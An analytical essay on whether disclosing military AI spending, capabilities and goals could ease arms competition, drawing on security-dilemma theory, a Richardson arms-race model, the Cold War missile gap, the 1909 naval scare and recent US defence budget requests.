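# Disclosing military AI spending and goals to reduce arms competition and worst-case planning

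## What states could disclose about military AI, and why it might matter

Armed forces now use artificial intelligence (AI) in most of what they do, from ordering spare parts to picking out targets, but they publish little about it. Governments therefore have to guess what their rivals are building. An old argument in the study of arms races holds that they overestimate, then buy weapons to match the estimate. If so, a state could ease competition in military AI by disclosing what it spends, what its systems can do, and what it intends to use them for. Its rivals would then lower their estimates and buy fewer weapons.

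Disclosing military AI spending and goals is a modest step because it doesn't require states to give up any weapons, but it can still fail to reduce arms competition. A rival may not believe the disclosure, or may find the truth more alarming than what it had assumed. Giving enough detail about AI systems to reassure a rival may also reveal how to defeat those systems.

### What militaries use AI for

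Much of military AI is used for routine work. Marijan (2025), in *Through a Glass, Darkly*, a study for the Canadian think tank CIGI, lists recruitment, training, logistics and equipment maintenance alongside surveillance and targeting. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, adds intelligence analysis, advice to commanders, and vehicles that manoeuvre and find targets on their own. Militaries have used some of these tools in the wars in Ukraine and the Middle East.

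How much a military use of AI worries a rival depends on the level at which it is used. Qi (2026) distinguishes three levels in *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI's Military Applications*. At the tactical level, AI shortens the time between spotting a target and firing on it. At the theatre level, it merges intelligence from many sources and helps commanders direct several services at once. At the strategic level, it may help one side find the other's nuclear forces, which could leave the weaker side wondering whether it must use its weapons early or lose them. A program that finds hidden missiles is far more alarming than one that predicts when a truck will break down, but both can look much the same from outside because each involves engineers, servers and a contract for data analysis.

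### The security dilemma and worst-case planning

In 1950, the American political scientist John Herz described the underlying problem as a security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe and lead them to respond. *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* (Xiao, 2025) summarises Herz's account as having three elements: a world without an authority that can protect states from one another, fear caused by uncertainty about others' intentions, and measures of self-protection that leave everyone less secure. Suppose a country buys AI software to track ships near its ports. Its neighbour cannot tell whether the software would also guide missiles against its fleet, so it orders autonomous submarines, and the first country now has a real reason to worry.

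Xiao, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, finds many of these features in the contest between the United States and China. The US government says its limits on technology exports protect national security, while the Chinese government sees them as an effort to hold China down.

Worst-case planning makes the dilemma more expensive because governments size their forces to the most dangerous plausible estimate of a rival instead of the most likely one. Suppose analysts estimate that a rival has between 200 and 2,000 drones that choose their own targets, with 500 the best guess. A government that plans for the likely case prepares for 500, and one that plans for the worst prepares for 2,000. If the rival then convinces the analysts that the number is between 400 and 700, the best guess hardly changes, but the worst case falls by almost two-thirds. When disclosure works, it does so mainly by lowering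 the top of the range, so an equally honest disclosure of 1,900 drones would not have reassured anyone.

Fear may not explain all of the build-up. Qi, who teaches at Peking University, accepts that each side invests more because it worries about falling behind, but argues that the predicament is worse than a plain security dilemma because both countries hope the technology will change the balance in their favour, rather than merely preserve what they have. If Qi is right, better information could remove the part of the build-up that comes from misjudgement, but not the part that comes from ambition. Nobody has measured how large each part is.

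### Two meanings of transparency

"Transparency" has two meanings in writing on AI. Computer scientists usually mean that a person can understand how a system reached its output, which is also called explainability. Researchers in international security mean that other states have access to information about a state's military spending, programmes, capabilities or goals. Marijan calls the first kind "internal transparency" when it concerns a military's own operators, and calls openness towards others "external transparency".

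A state's military AI can be transparent to its own personnel but not to other states, or the reverse. The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023 and which 54 states had endorsed by early 2025, asks that military AI be transparent to each state's own "relevant defense personnel". An army could fully meet that standard and tell its neighbours nothing. The two kinds of transparency can overlap, since a state might describe to others how it checks that its officers understand a system before they use it. From here on, "transparency" means openness between states.

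Disclosure is narrower still: a state's deliberate release of such information, publicly or privately to a rival.

### Investments, capabilities and goals

Marijan quotes the political scientists Bernard Finel and Kristin Lord, whose definition of political transparency covers a government's preferences, intentions and capabilities. For military AI, it helps to add investments, meaning the money, staff and compute (the processing power that trains and runs AI systems) that a state commits. A state can also disclose its capabilities, meaning what its systems can do and how reliably, and its goals, including military doctrine, intended uses and the limits it accepts.

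Spending figures are probably the easiest of these to publish, but they reveal little about performance. *AI and International Stability* (2021), from the Washington think tank CNAS, gives the example of Germany in the Second World War, which moved funds from proven weapons into jet engines, ballistic missiles and helicopters, none of which matured until after the war. An enemy with an accurate copy of the German budget would have overrated the threat. Spending figures can also lead a rival to underrate a threat, because AI has both civilian and military uses. An image-recognition program that a company built to inspect crops may, with some changes, pick out vehicles for a drone. Forces in Ukraine have relied on commercial off-the-shelf tools of this general sort, and an army that does so gains a capability that private investors paid to develop. CNAS compares AI to computers or the internal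 combustion engine, and defence ministries have no separate budget line for the combustion engine.

Knowing what a military AI system can do also does not reveal how its owner intends to use it. A rival could know exactly how well a program recognises tanks and still not know whether commanders would let the program fire without human approval, or whether it will be used by units that guard a border or units that train to cross one.

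Stated goals leave the opposite gap. Israel has maintained that its AI systems do not select targets in Gaza without human involvement, but Marijan notes that it has released little about how those systems work, and the assurance did not satisfy its critics. The American rule on autonomous weapons, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, is public and fairly detailed. It calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force and requires senior officials to review certain weapons before development and again before fielding, but it does not disclose how many weapons have gone through that review. Nuclear doctrine can likewise leave a state's purpose unclear. In a November 2025 document, China restated its promise never to use nuclear weapons first, but according to the Arms Control Association's *China Signals Continuity in Nuclear Policy Paper* (2025), the document gave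 only a limited glimpse of why the country was building so many more of them.

Goals also go out of date the fastest. A new leader can drop a doctrine quickly, whereas a fleet takes years to build. This is one reason defence planners tend to give more weight to a rival's capabilities than to its stated goals. However, CNAS observes that policymakers generally judge adversaries on capabilities and intentions together, and that the shift towards AI could weaken their understanding of both.

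### Why software is harder to count than ships

Military AI is hard to disclose in numbers because it has no obvious unit to count. States have exchanged numbers even about nuclear forces, using units that both sides recognised. Marijan points out that some have disclosed how many delivery systems they hold and roughly how many warheads. Warships are easy to count because each takes years to build in a yard that satellites can photograph. A trained model, however, is a file that its owner can easily copy to a thousand machines. A drone that chooses its own targets may look exactly like one that waits for a pilot's command, and an update can turn the second into the first overnight. Chips and data centres are easier to count, but civilian users share many of them.

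CNAS inferred that as military power moves into software, governments may find it harder to judge who is stronger, and the risk of miscalculation may rise. A state may not even know how capable its own AI systems are, because they can perform well in testing and fail under other conditions. Marijan gives the example of a reconnaissance system that works in Ukraine but may not work in a desert. An honest state disclosing what such a system can do would have to limit the claim to the places where it had tried the system, and a rival that plans for the worst case would ignore that qualification.

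CNAS also raised the possibility that AI could instead make military power much easier to see, by gathering and analysing intelligence, and so prevent some conflicts that would have started by mistake. Both effects may well occur together, with tanks and ships becoming easier to see while the software inside them becomes harder to see.

### Telling everyone, telling a rival, and getting found out

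A state that publishes a budget or a doctrine is addressing its allies, its voters and its own officials as well as its rival. CNAS notes that officials who want more careful testing can point to a published principle when they argue with colleagues. The drawback is that leaders who speak in public feel pressure to look strong.

Private disclosure to a rival avoids some of the problems of public disclosure. The two sides can ask follow-up questions and send a message only to the people it concerns, and both are under less pressure to save face. But such talks would do the most good when trust is lowest, which is also when they are hardest to hold.

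Rivals also learn about each other by spying. But a state usually cannot tell how much a rival has learned this way, so it cannot count on the rival having been reassured. Spying also means that no government starts from total ignorance, so a disclosure has value only where it adds to or confirms what the rival's intelligence services already believe.

Marijan cites James Marquardt, who argues that powerful countries such as the United States promote transparency for their own strategic purposes. When a stronger state calls for openness, a weaker one may reasonably ask what it hopes to find out.

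### Confidence-building measures and verification

Disclosure is a type of confidence-building measure, a usually voluntary step, such as a notification or data exchange, that aims to reduce misjudgement without limiting weapons. The idea developed during the Cold War, after the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 showed the United States and the Soviet Union how easily a misunderstanding might start a war neither wanted. CNAS follows the scholar Marie-France Desjardins in sorting these measures into information-sharing and communication, arrangements for inspectors and observers, "rules of the road" for military operations, and limits on readiness and operations. For military AI, a state might warn a neighbour before sending autonomous boats into disputed waters and explain how they will behave if another vessel comes close. Arms control goes further by obliging states to give up certain weapons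 or uses of them.

Verification means checking whether a state's declarations are true and its promises kept. If a state declares that a human approves every shot its drones fire, an inspector would probably have to look at the software or records of its use to verify the claim. The inspector's government might learn from those records how to fool the drones. Marijan warns that too much openness could show hostile actors how to corrupt a system's data or interfere with its operation.

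### From early proposals to official language

Proposals to share information about military AI go back at least to 2015, when the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute published a paper that Marijan describes. It suggested that states meeting under the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons tell one another about their procedures for deploying weapons and the human control they keep over them. The United States published a summary of its military AI strategy in 2019 and adopted ethical principles early in 2020. Both dealt mainly with goals and conduct.

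The CNAS paper of January 2021 suggested, among many other ideas, direct talks between militaries in which each side could ask about investments that might threaten stability, such as automation in nuclear operations. It listed these ideas for further study but did not recommend them. It also judged that military spending on AI was still "relatively modest" and that talk of an arms race was overblown, though that assessment reflects conditions in 2021.

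China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs set out its view in December 2021 in its *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications*. Lonergan highlights its passage on "the deepening of strategic miscalculation" and the loss of mutual trust. Both governments, or at least experts close to them, had thus named misjudgement as a danger well before either government offered to disclose its spending. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. By stating this limit, they disclosed something about their goals. Chinese scholars have since gone somewhat further than their government. Xiao called in 2025 for managed competition based on transparency and predictability, and Qi suggested in 2026 that the two countries might one day share some of their practices for testing military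 AI.

By the autumn of 2026, ahead of talks that led to a new US-Chinese dialogue on AI, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was speaking of "moving from opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers. In November he said that the dialogue should prevent misunderstandings between the two systems, as Shi and Liu (2026) reported in *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China*. This is close to the language of the security dilemma, but much narrower in scope. The September proposal concerned warnings about AI incidents that touch national security, and Bessent did not offer to reveal military budgets or programmes.

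The latest disclosure about goals came on 20 November 2026, when Bessent said that President Donald Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that no major operation should begin without them (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). In the Chinese state news agency's account of the same meeting, Xi asked both countries to guard against AI's security risks and keep AI under human control, but the account does not mention military decisions (Xiong, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026). Such summaries leave out a great deal, so the omission does not show that Xi refused the pledge. Still, the public record of the military pledge rests on Bessent's description.

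## How secrecy leads states to overestimate rivals and build too much

A government that cannot see a rival's military AI still has to decide how much of its own to buy. The case against secrecy is that it pushes this government to buy too much, by a series of steps that each look reasonable:

1. The rival hides a programme, so analysts lack basic facts about it, such as how many systems are in service.
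2. Analysts fill the hole with assumptions. Several assumptions fit the little they know, so their estimates spread over a wide range.
3. Planners size their own forces to the high end of that range.
4. The forces they buy show up in budgets, factories and exercises, while the fear that led to the purchase stays out of sight.
5. The rival sees a build-up with no obvious cause, suspects a hostile one, and goes through the same steps from its own side.

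Planners tend to choose high estimates because a government that overestimates its rival wastes money, while one that underestimates it may lose a war.

Robert Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, uses a story from Rousseau to explain how states can end up arming against each other when none wants to attack. A group of hunters can trap a stag only if all of them stay at their posts. A hunter who suspects that another will run off after a rabbit does better to run first. States that would all prefer mutual restraint may all arm because each fears being the only one to hold back. The more harm misplaced trust would do, the less suspicion it takes to make a state arm. A country that could survive a surprise attack can wait to see what its rival does. Americans who opposed a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb thought their country could withstand a temporary Soviet lead,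 while the programme's supporters thought a Soviet lead would almost certainly bring catastrophe.

Governments also tend to underrate how threatening they look. When the US Senate considered the NATO treaty in 1949, a senator suggested to Secretary of State Dean Acheson that only a country planning aggression had cause to fear it. Acheson agreed, and quoted the Bible on the guilty who flee when nobody pursues them. This reasoning made a Soviet objection to the treaty evidence that the Soviets planned aggression. Jervis adds that officials who think this way see no drawback to arming except the expense, so they buy more when in doubt.

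### Jervis's two conditions

Not every purchase of arms sets off a race. In Jervis's account, two conditions decide how strongly the security dilemma operates.

One factor is the offence-defence balance, meaning whether it is easier to destroy another army and take its territory than to protect one's own. Jervis explains this partly in terms of money. Suppose a rival spends a dollar on forces that could attack. If a state can offset them with 50 cents of defences, its response is smaller than the increase that provoked it, any counter-response is smaller still, and the race dies out. If the state needs two dollars, the race speeds up.

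The other condition is whether outsiders can tell defensive arms from offensive ones. A fort cannot move, so a neighbour that builds only forts is probably not planning an invasion. Where the difference is visible, peaceful states can recognise one another, and they get some warning when a state begins to prepare an attack. Jervis combines the conditions into four situations:

| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
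|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive arms look alike** | Most dangerous: peaceful states have to arm as aggressors do | The dilemma exists, but states can often all be fairly secure |
| **The two can be told apart** | No dilemma, but attack may pay; an aggressor's purchases give warning | Safest |

Jervis thought that most of history comes closest to a situation in which defence is easier than attack, but weapons for the two are hard to tell apart. In that situation, the kinds of weapons a state buys reveal little about its intentions, but the amount it spends is important evidence. This is a good theoretical reason to publish military budgets, although Jervis warns that a state may spend heavily because it is frightened rather than aggressive. The argument applies less well to AI, because a budget is a poor measure of what software can do.

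Nobody yet knows whether AI favours attack or defence. Software that steers cheap interceptors into incoming missiles would help a defender, while software that finds targets within seconds would help whoever shoots first. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, judge that wars involving smaller powers are likely to speed up competition in military AI, because they show everyone which systems work. They argue that whether this makes war between great powers more likely depends partly on which side the technology favours. Early evidence can mislead. After the 1973 Arab-Israeli war, some analysts concluded that cheap anti-tank and anti-aircraft missiles had restored the defender's advantage, but closer study of the same war cast doubt on that conclusion.

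The nuclear case is clearer, though the labels may seem reversed. Jervis treats a weapon under mutual deterrence as defensive if it is useful only for retaliation, and as offensive if it could help its owner escape retaliation. Missile submarines are therefore defensive, and the forces that hunt them are offensive. An AI system that tracks submarines would threaten a nuclear rival even if the navy that bought it wanted only to protect merchant ships. A navy would also be most reluctant to reveal the true performance of this kind of system.

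Governments' beliefs about whether attackers or defenders have the advantage can matter as much as who actually has it. Before 1914, European leaders thought the attacker would win quickly, so they armed fast and planned to strike first. Trenches and machine guns soon proved them wrong. States could similarly race to build AI weapons for quick victories that turn out to be impossible.

### An arms race in two equations

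The British scientist Lewis Fry Richardson described arms races with two simple equations, in which each state's purchases respond to the other's arsenal. Jervis remarks that the theory fits the years before the First World War well, because states then adjusted their defence budgets sharply in response to one another's. Adding one term to the equations also shows the effect of overestimating a rival.

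Take two identical states whose levels of arms are *x* and *y*. The first state changes its level at the rate

a·w·y − m·x + g

and the second does the same with *x* and *y* swapped. Here *a* is how strongly a state reacts to each unit of arms it thinks its rival has, and *w* is the factor by which it overestimates that number. The drag from the cost of arms already bought is *m*. The last term, *g*, covers whatever the state would buy regardless of the rival's arsenal, out of ambition or an old grievance, for instance.

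Arms stop changing when the rate is zero. Since the states are identical, *x* equals *y* at that point, and the level works out at g/(m − a·w). With a = 0.5, m = 1 and g = 10, it depends on *w* as follows:

| Overestimate (w) | Level at which each state's arms settle |
|---|---|
| 1 (accurate) | 20 |
| 1.2 | 25 |
| 1.5 | 40 |
| 1.8 | 100 |
| 2 or more | Never; arms grow without limit |

An overestimate of 50 per cent doubles the arms on both sides, because each state also responds to weapons that the other bought because of its own overestimate. For the same reason, modest corrections can greatly reduce arms. The planners who prepared for 2,000 enemy drones had a best guess of 500. If 500 was also the true number, their *w* was 4, far into the region where the race never settles. Information that cut their worst case to 700 would lower *w* to 1.4, and if both sides' *w* fell to that level,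 arms would settle at about 33.

One state can get part of this benefit by disclosing alone. Suppose both states begin with *w* at 1.5 and arms at 40, and then one discloses enough that its rival stops overestimating it. The rival's arms fall to 24. The discloser still overestimates the rival, but because the rival has fewer arms, the discloser's own arms fall to 28.

Disclosure doesn't change *g*. If both states see each other accurately but *g* is 20 instead of 10, arms settle at 40, the same level as when each overestimated the other by half. An observer who saw only the arsenals couldn't tell whether fear or ambition was driving the race. Qi suspects that ambition is part of what drives the United States and China.

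This example is an illustration rather than a forecast, because its values are invented and nobody has measured *w* for military AI. Real governments also have limited budgets, so their spending can't grow forever. A contest to be first with a new capability needs a different kind of model, since being slightly ahead may matter more than how much each side has in total.

### What AI adds

Overestimation is an old problem, but there are several reasons to expect a large *w* for AI.

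Planners have to estimate what a rival will have when their own weapons are ready, possibly years from now. A navy that orders a ship today has to guess what software it will face over decades of service, and the range of possibilities widens with each year. In the AI Prospects essay *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*, the engineer Eric Drexler points out that even experts disagree about what AI can do today. States also don't know what their rivals have stolen from them, or what AI will be able to do once it takes over more of its own development. Drexler expects this uncertainty to last however much governments spend on intelligence, and warns that what one side considers reasonable hedging can look like aggression to the other.

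Software is already hard to count, and secret testing makes its abilities even harder to judge. Alan Hickey notes in *The GPT Dilemma* (2024) that developers often test civilian models in the open, while armed forces usually test theirs covertly. The owner of a model can also give it new abilities cheaply through fine-tuning, or further training on a narrower set of data. An analyst who finds no sign of a military model therefore has little evidence that a rival lacks one.

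GPT in Hickey's title stands for "general-purpose technology". The dilemma is that foundation models, which are large models that can be adapted to many tasks, strengthen a country's armed forces as well as making its economy more productive. Every government has good economic reasons to adopt them, but doing so gives its rivals some reason to worry. Hickey, who wrote the paper while at OpenAI, argues that this problem comes before the one Jervis described. A rival needs to know whether a data centre is military before it can usefully ask whether it is offensive or defensive.

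Hickey rates how easily outsiders can tell civilian from military purposes at each stage of a model's development. The distinction is hardest to draw at the start, where data rates low and algorithms very low because the same ones serve either purpose. Computing power rates low to medium, since few machines make advanced chips and large installations are visible. But processors that a government bought for climate modelling could also run war simulations. The finished model's purpose is no clearer, and it becomes more ambiguous as the model's abilities become more general. A system for medical diagnosis, for example, might also sort battlefield casualties. Software built around a model rates medium, and only military hardware rates high.

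Rivals could sometimes infer a military system's purpose more easily when its capabilities were narrow. Hickey recalls that in 2009 Vladimir Putin favoured an American plan to put Aegis missile defences in the Black Sea, because Aegis could stop shorter-range missiles of the kind Iran had but would do little against Russia's. A more general model that learned to predict the paths of medium-range missiles might also handle long-range ones, so rivals could no longer tell from the system's limits what it was for. Hickey concedes that the interceptors would probably need changing too, which would take time and might be visible.

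Because of this ambiguity, a worst-case planner can count a rival's whole technology industry as potential military strength and reach an enormous estimate without getting any facts wrong. Hickey thinks the same models could also reduce the ambiguity by helping analysts search large amounts of evidence for military activity, unless fabricated material contaminates that evidence first.

### The missile gap

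The best-documented test of the mechanism began in August 1957, when the Soviet news agency announced the successful flight of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM). Within weeks, the same type of rocket launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. That December, US intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 ICBMs in operation sometime between mid-1960 and mid-1961. According to the CIA's *History of the "Missile Gap"* (1970), the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the sense that the contest was intensifying, both in policy statements and in private conversations with American officials.

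The Americans monitored the missile's test flights and could work out its range and probable accuracy with some confidence, but they had very little evidence about how many the Soviet Union was making or where it was putting them. According to a briefing note from February 1961, analysts would have preferred to give no numbers but felt they had to, because the missile was "the single unanswerable threat to US security" and American defence planners needed a figure.

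So the analysts reasoned from what the Soviet Union was capable of and what they thought it would want. Because they couldn't watch most of the country, they decided that missile sites could exist even without firm evidence of them. This was sensible, but it meant that finding no sites could hardly lower the estimate. In February 1960 they projected 140 to 200 launchers by mid-1961.

Spy satellites settled the matter, though a 1975 CIA study also credits human sources and intercepted communications. According to Dwayne Day's *Of Myths and Missiles*, the first successful satellite mission, in August 1960, narrowed the uncertainty, but only a mission in late 1961 proved definitively that there were no missile fields hidden in Siberia. In September 1961 a new intelligence estimate put the Soviet force at 10 to 25 launchers, and the CIA later judged even this somewhat high. The previous year's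 projection had been at least five times too high.

The analysts correctly judged what Soviet industry could do but misjudged what Soviet leaders had decided to do. The CIA concluded that sometime in 1958 Moscow had decided to deploy only a few of its cumbersome first missiles and to continue working on a better design. Honestly disclosing that plan could have prevented years of alarm in the United States. But like any state that is weaker than it looks, the Soviet Union had a good reason for secrecy, because disclosure would also have revealed how weak its missile force was while its leaders were benefiting from the force's reputation.

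The overestimate had causes besides secrecy. American agencies shared their evidence, yet the Air Force often estimated more Soviet launchers than the agreed figure and the Army often estimated fewer. British analysts with very similar raw intelligence came closer to the truth about Soviet ICBMs. The CIA's *What Was the Missile Gap?* explains that the "gap" compared the missiles the United States had programmed with mistaken projections of what the Soviet Union would build. Politics magnified the error when the gap became a major issue in the 1960 presidential election.

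Robert McNamara, who became Secretary of Defense in January 1961, said in a WGBH interview, *Robert McNamara Gaining Defense Expertise*, that within about a month he had concluded that there was a gap, but in America's favour. He remembered some 6,000 American strategic warheads against about 300 Soviet ones. He said the Air Force had been wrong in good faith and the CIA had been right. The CIA's own history gives the agency less credit, because the CIA had helped to write the estimates that the history calls gross overestimates.

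### Why the build-up went on

A mistaken estimate was apparently not the only thing driving American missile purchases. If it had been, they should have slowed after 1961, but by September 1967 the United States had 1,000 Minuteman launchers on land and 656 launchers on Polaris submarines.

McNamara explained those numbers in his "Mutual Deterrence" speech (1967) by saying that planners must assume a "worst plausible case" about both an enemy's capabilities and its intentions. Satellites had counted the missiles the Soviet Union had in 1961, but they couldn't show how many it would have in 1967, and it clearly had the industry to build many more. McNamara conceded that with more accurate information about Soviet plans, the United States would not have needed so large an arsenal. He also thought that the Soviet build-up was partly a reaction to the American one. His concession suggests that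 disclosure can help restrain an arms race, but that disclosing current forces is not enough if planners fear future ones.

However, McNamara had a reason to present the surplus as prudence, because he had ordered much of it himself. According to the National Security Archive (2021), both superpowers also wanted to avoid inferiority and gain strategic advantage. American planners also liked missiles for reasons that had little to do with Soviet numbers, such as the missiles' speed and the lack of any known defence against them. McNamara said in his speech that whether Moscow was seeking the ability to win with a first strike was "in a sense" irrelevant, because the United States would maintain its forces in any case. In Richardson's terms, part of the American build-up came from *g*, and no Soviet disclosure would have removed it.

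RealClearHistory's *Blame Bad Numbers for ICBM Scare* (2021) holds that the missile gap helped set patterns in the nuclear arms race that lasted throughout the Cold War. That is plausible, but the influence of one bad estimate is hard to separate from everything else that kept the United States and the Soviet Union competing.

American analysts had once overestimated Soviet missile building by a wide margin, but they later underestimated it and were slow to see a real buildup. A 1965 intelligence estimate forecast between 514 and 582 operational Soviet ICBM launchers for the 1968 fiscal year. *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson* raised that forecast to between 600 and 700.

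### The naval scare of 1909

Half a century earlier, Britain had a similar fright about German battleships, even though Germany was already disclosing its plans. Germany's Fleet Laws set out a public timetable for building warships. Based on that timetable, the British expected Germany to have no more than 13 dreadnoughts (modern battleships and battle cruisers) by the spring of 1912.

In late 1908 the Admiralty, which ran the Royal Navy, learned that German shipyards had received orders ahead of schedule. Matthew Seligmann's *Intelligence Information and the 1909 Naval Scare* shows that the information was good. The naval attaché in Berlin reported early contracts and stockpiled materials. Sir Trevor Dawson, an arms executive who helped the Admiralty, was refused entry to the Schichau shipyard in Danzig, so he walked out on the ice in front and saw the beginnings of a large battleship where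 a cruiser had recently stood. Dawson also reported that the arms maker Krupp was buying extraordinary amounts of nickel, an ingredient of armour plate.

The Admiralty now expected Germany to have 17 dreadnoughts by 1912, and thought 21 were possible, while Britain would have 18. Britain had ordered only two the year before. Crowds took up the slogan "We want eight and we won't wait", and after months of argument the cabinet agreed to a large building programme.

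Germany had ten in the spring of 1912. It did not reach 21 until after the First World War had begun.

In March 1909 Admiral von Tirpitz, who ran the German naval office, admitted that two contracts had been promised early. He said the aim was to get a better price and the ships would not be finished any sooner, which proved true. The British Admiralty had wrongly assumed that ships begun early would also be finished early. It knew how well equipped the German yards were, but apparently not how often the German navy's bureaucracy and late deliveries of armour delayed them. The yards still needed 36 to 40 months to build a large ship.

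By then British officials had stopped believing Tirpitz, who had always denied ordering ships ahead of time. Admiral Fisher, the head of the Royal Navy, wanted "a large margin against lying". A Foreign Office clerk said that what mattered was what the Germans could do, whatever they said they were doing. Seligmann thinks the worst-case reading was probably prudent rather than paranoid. Either way, Germany's published timetable had kept British estimates fairly low while the British trusted it, and a small secret departure from it did great damage.

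The scare is better evidence for the early steps of the mechanism than for the last, in which the rival builds more in response. The Admiralty overestimated German building and Britain bought more ships, but German construction had not surged by 1912. Ships ordered in response would barely have been ready by then, so the number completed doesn't show whether Germany reacted. It is also unclear whether Britain built too much. Winston Churchill, who had opposed the larger programme in cabinet, later wrote that he had been right about the number of German ships but had underestimated the danger, and he was glad of the extra British ships when war came.

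### When the rival is hostile

Churchill's second thoughts point to the most serious objection to blaming arms races on poor information, which is that some rivals do intend harm. Better information about them would justify arming, and a government that had learned to distrust its fears might arm too late.

Jervis gives the standard example, British policy toward Hitler. Many in Britain came to believe that the First World War had grown out of mutual fear, and they were determined not to repeat it. They therefore tended to see Hitler as a leader with limited and legitimate grievances, whom a fairer settlement would satisfy. The resulting policy was well designed to avoid a needless conflict with a Germany that wanted only security, but Germany wanted more, and Jervis writes that the policy "helped destroy Europe". France had been more suspicious of Germany throughout, which may have caused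 avoidable hostility in the 1920s.

Germany's stated goals did not help other states judge its intentions. In January 1939 Mussolini assured Prime Minister Neville Chamberlain that Hitler was arming for defence. Chamberlain replied that German forces were already too strong for any combination of powers to attack them successfully, and asked what further armaments could be for. The scale of German arms was better evidence than the official explanation, though by then it was very late. Secrecy can also hide a threat entirely, as it did with much of the Soviet biological weapons programme.

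Charles Glaser's *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (1997) defends Jervis's approach against this kind of objection. States with fundamentally compatible goals can still end up in competition and at war, so a rival's build-up does not by itself prove hostile intent. Glaser also argues that arming can backfire even against a rival with some desire for conquest, because a rival that feels less secure has another reason to expand and becomes harder to deter. A state facing such a rival should prefer forces that can stop an attack without threatening one, where such forces exist. They may be hard to identify with AI, which weakens the advice.

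Drexler replies that nobody can be confident of winning an AI arms race, so even ambitious governments should find cooperation appealing. That would persuade a cautious government, but one that thinks it is falling behind anyway may prefer to gamble on racing. Drexler himself worries that a state facing defeat in the race might take extreme measures.

Jervis argues more narrowly that inspection can ease the security dilemma when each side is willing to cooperate if it expects the other to, and the same applies to disclosure. Even a perfect system could not guarantee that a peaceful rival will stay peaceful, but it would relieve immediate fears and give warning if the rival changed course. If a government is already set on expansion, the information could help its neighbours arm sooner and buy the right weapons, but it would not lead them to buy less.

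## What is publicly known about military AI spending and goals

No country publishes anything about military AI comparable to the German shipbuilding timetable that gave the British Admiralty a starting point in 1909. The United States comes closest, with budget documents that list AI and autonomy under their own headings, but three documents give three different costs for one programme. China publishes its total defence budget and some principles about AI, and outsiders have to infer the rest.

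### The American budget requests

The US Department of Defense, now also called the Department of War, first gave autonomy its own section in its budget request for fiscal 2026, which began in October 2025. It requested $13.4 billion for autonomy, according to DefenseScoop's *Billions for new uncrewed systems and drone-killing tech*. Defense Daily's *DoD Says Budget Request Includes $13 Billion For Autonomy And Related Systems* lists $9.4 billion for aircraft, $1.7 billion for surface vessels, $734 million for underwater systems and $210 million for ground systems. About nine-tenths of the money was therefore for vehicles, and the category includes vehicles that people steer by remote control.

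The request for fiscal 2027, published in April 2026, is far larger. The Department of War's *Overview* (2026) puts AI, together with the networks that link sensors, commanders and weapons, at $58.5 billion:

| Part of the 2027 request | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Data centres and other computing infrastructure (the "AI Arsenal") | 46.0 |
| Building AI tools into equipment and daily work | 6.8 |
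| Two command systems, Maven Smart System and Joint Fires Network | 2.3 |
| Research on AI methods | 2.2 |
| Not itemised | 1.2 |

A separate $54.0 billion would pay for autonomous and remotely operated systems, four times the 2026 request.

Most of this money depended on reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass a budget bill by simple majority. Congress normally funds the military through annual spending bills, but the administration wanted $350 billion of its $1.45 trillion total to come through reconciliation. This one-time portion included the whole AI Arsenal and $39.2 billion of the money for autonomous systems.

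Much of the drone money would go to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a little-known office that tests drones and the software that coordinates them. Its budget would rise from $225.9 million to as much as $54.6 billion, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) reports that this would apparently be the largest one-year increase for any defence programme or office.

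Congress has offered much less. The House Appropriations Committee offered the group the $1 billion that the Pentagon had requested in annual appropriations, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 Defense Budget* (2026). The Senate committee's bill adds $3 billion for it, as part of $6.2 billion for drones and defences against them, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*. After the November elections, McDougall (2026), in *Blue wave presages a defense-spending showdown*, judged that a reconciliation bill was probably no longer an option. Later that month, Beinart (2026), in *Coons*, reported that the top Democrat on the Senate's defence spending subcommittee thought Congress had run out of time for one and expected total defence spending closer to $1 trillion.

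An analyst in Beijing who took the April request as a forecast would probably have overestimated American drone spending by tens of billions of dollars. Publishing a request can raise a rival's estimate because the request includes money that the legislature may refuse.

### What the American documents leave out

The Pentagon itemises missiles far more precisely than drones. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026), which covers one-time funding, lists $6.1 billion for the Army to buy 1,429 Patriot interceptors. It also lists $16.9 billion for uncrewed air, land and sea systems but gives no quantities or models, so a rival has to guess what that money will buy.

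Some of the money is secret. A $2.4 billion item called "AI-Enabled Deterrence" is described only as speeding up "disruptive capabilities", and the details are classified. Comptroller data also list $74.3 billion for unspecified classified programmes in 2027, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How ’27 Budget Requests Compare*, which is more than the entire declared request for AI. If a tenth of that were for AI, the American total would be about $7 billion higher, but outsiders cannot tell what the share is.

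American lawmakers have had trouble getting information too. According to the Congressional Research Service, a Senate defence policy bill would restrict funding for the autonomous warfare group and the defence secretary's travel until the Pentagon submits reports that earlier laws required.

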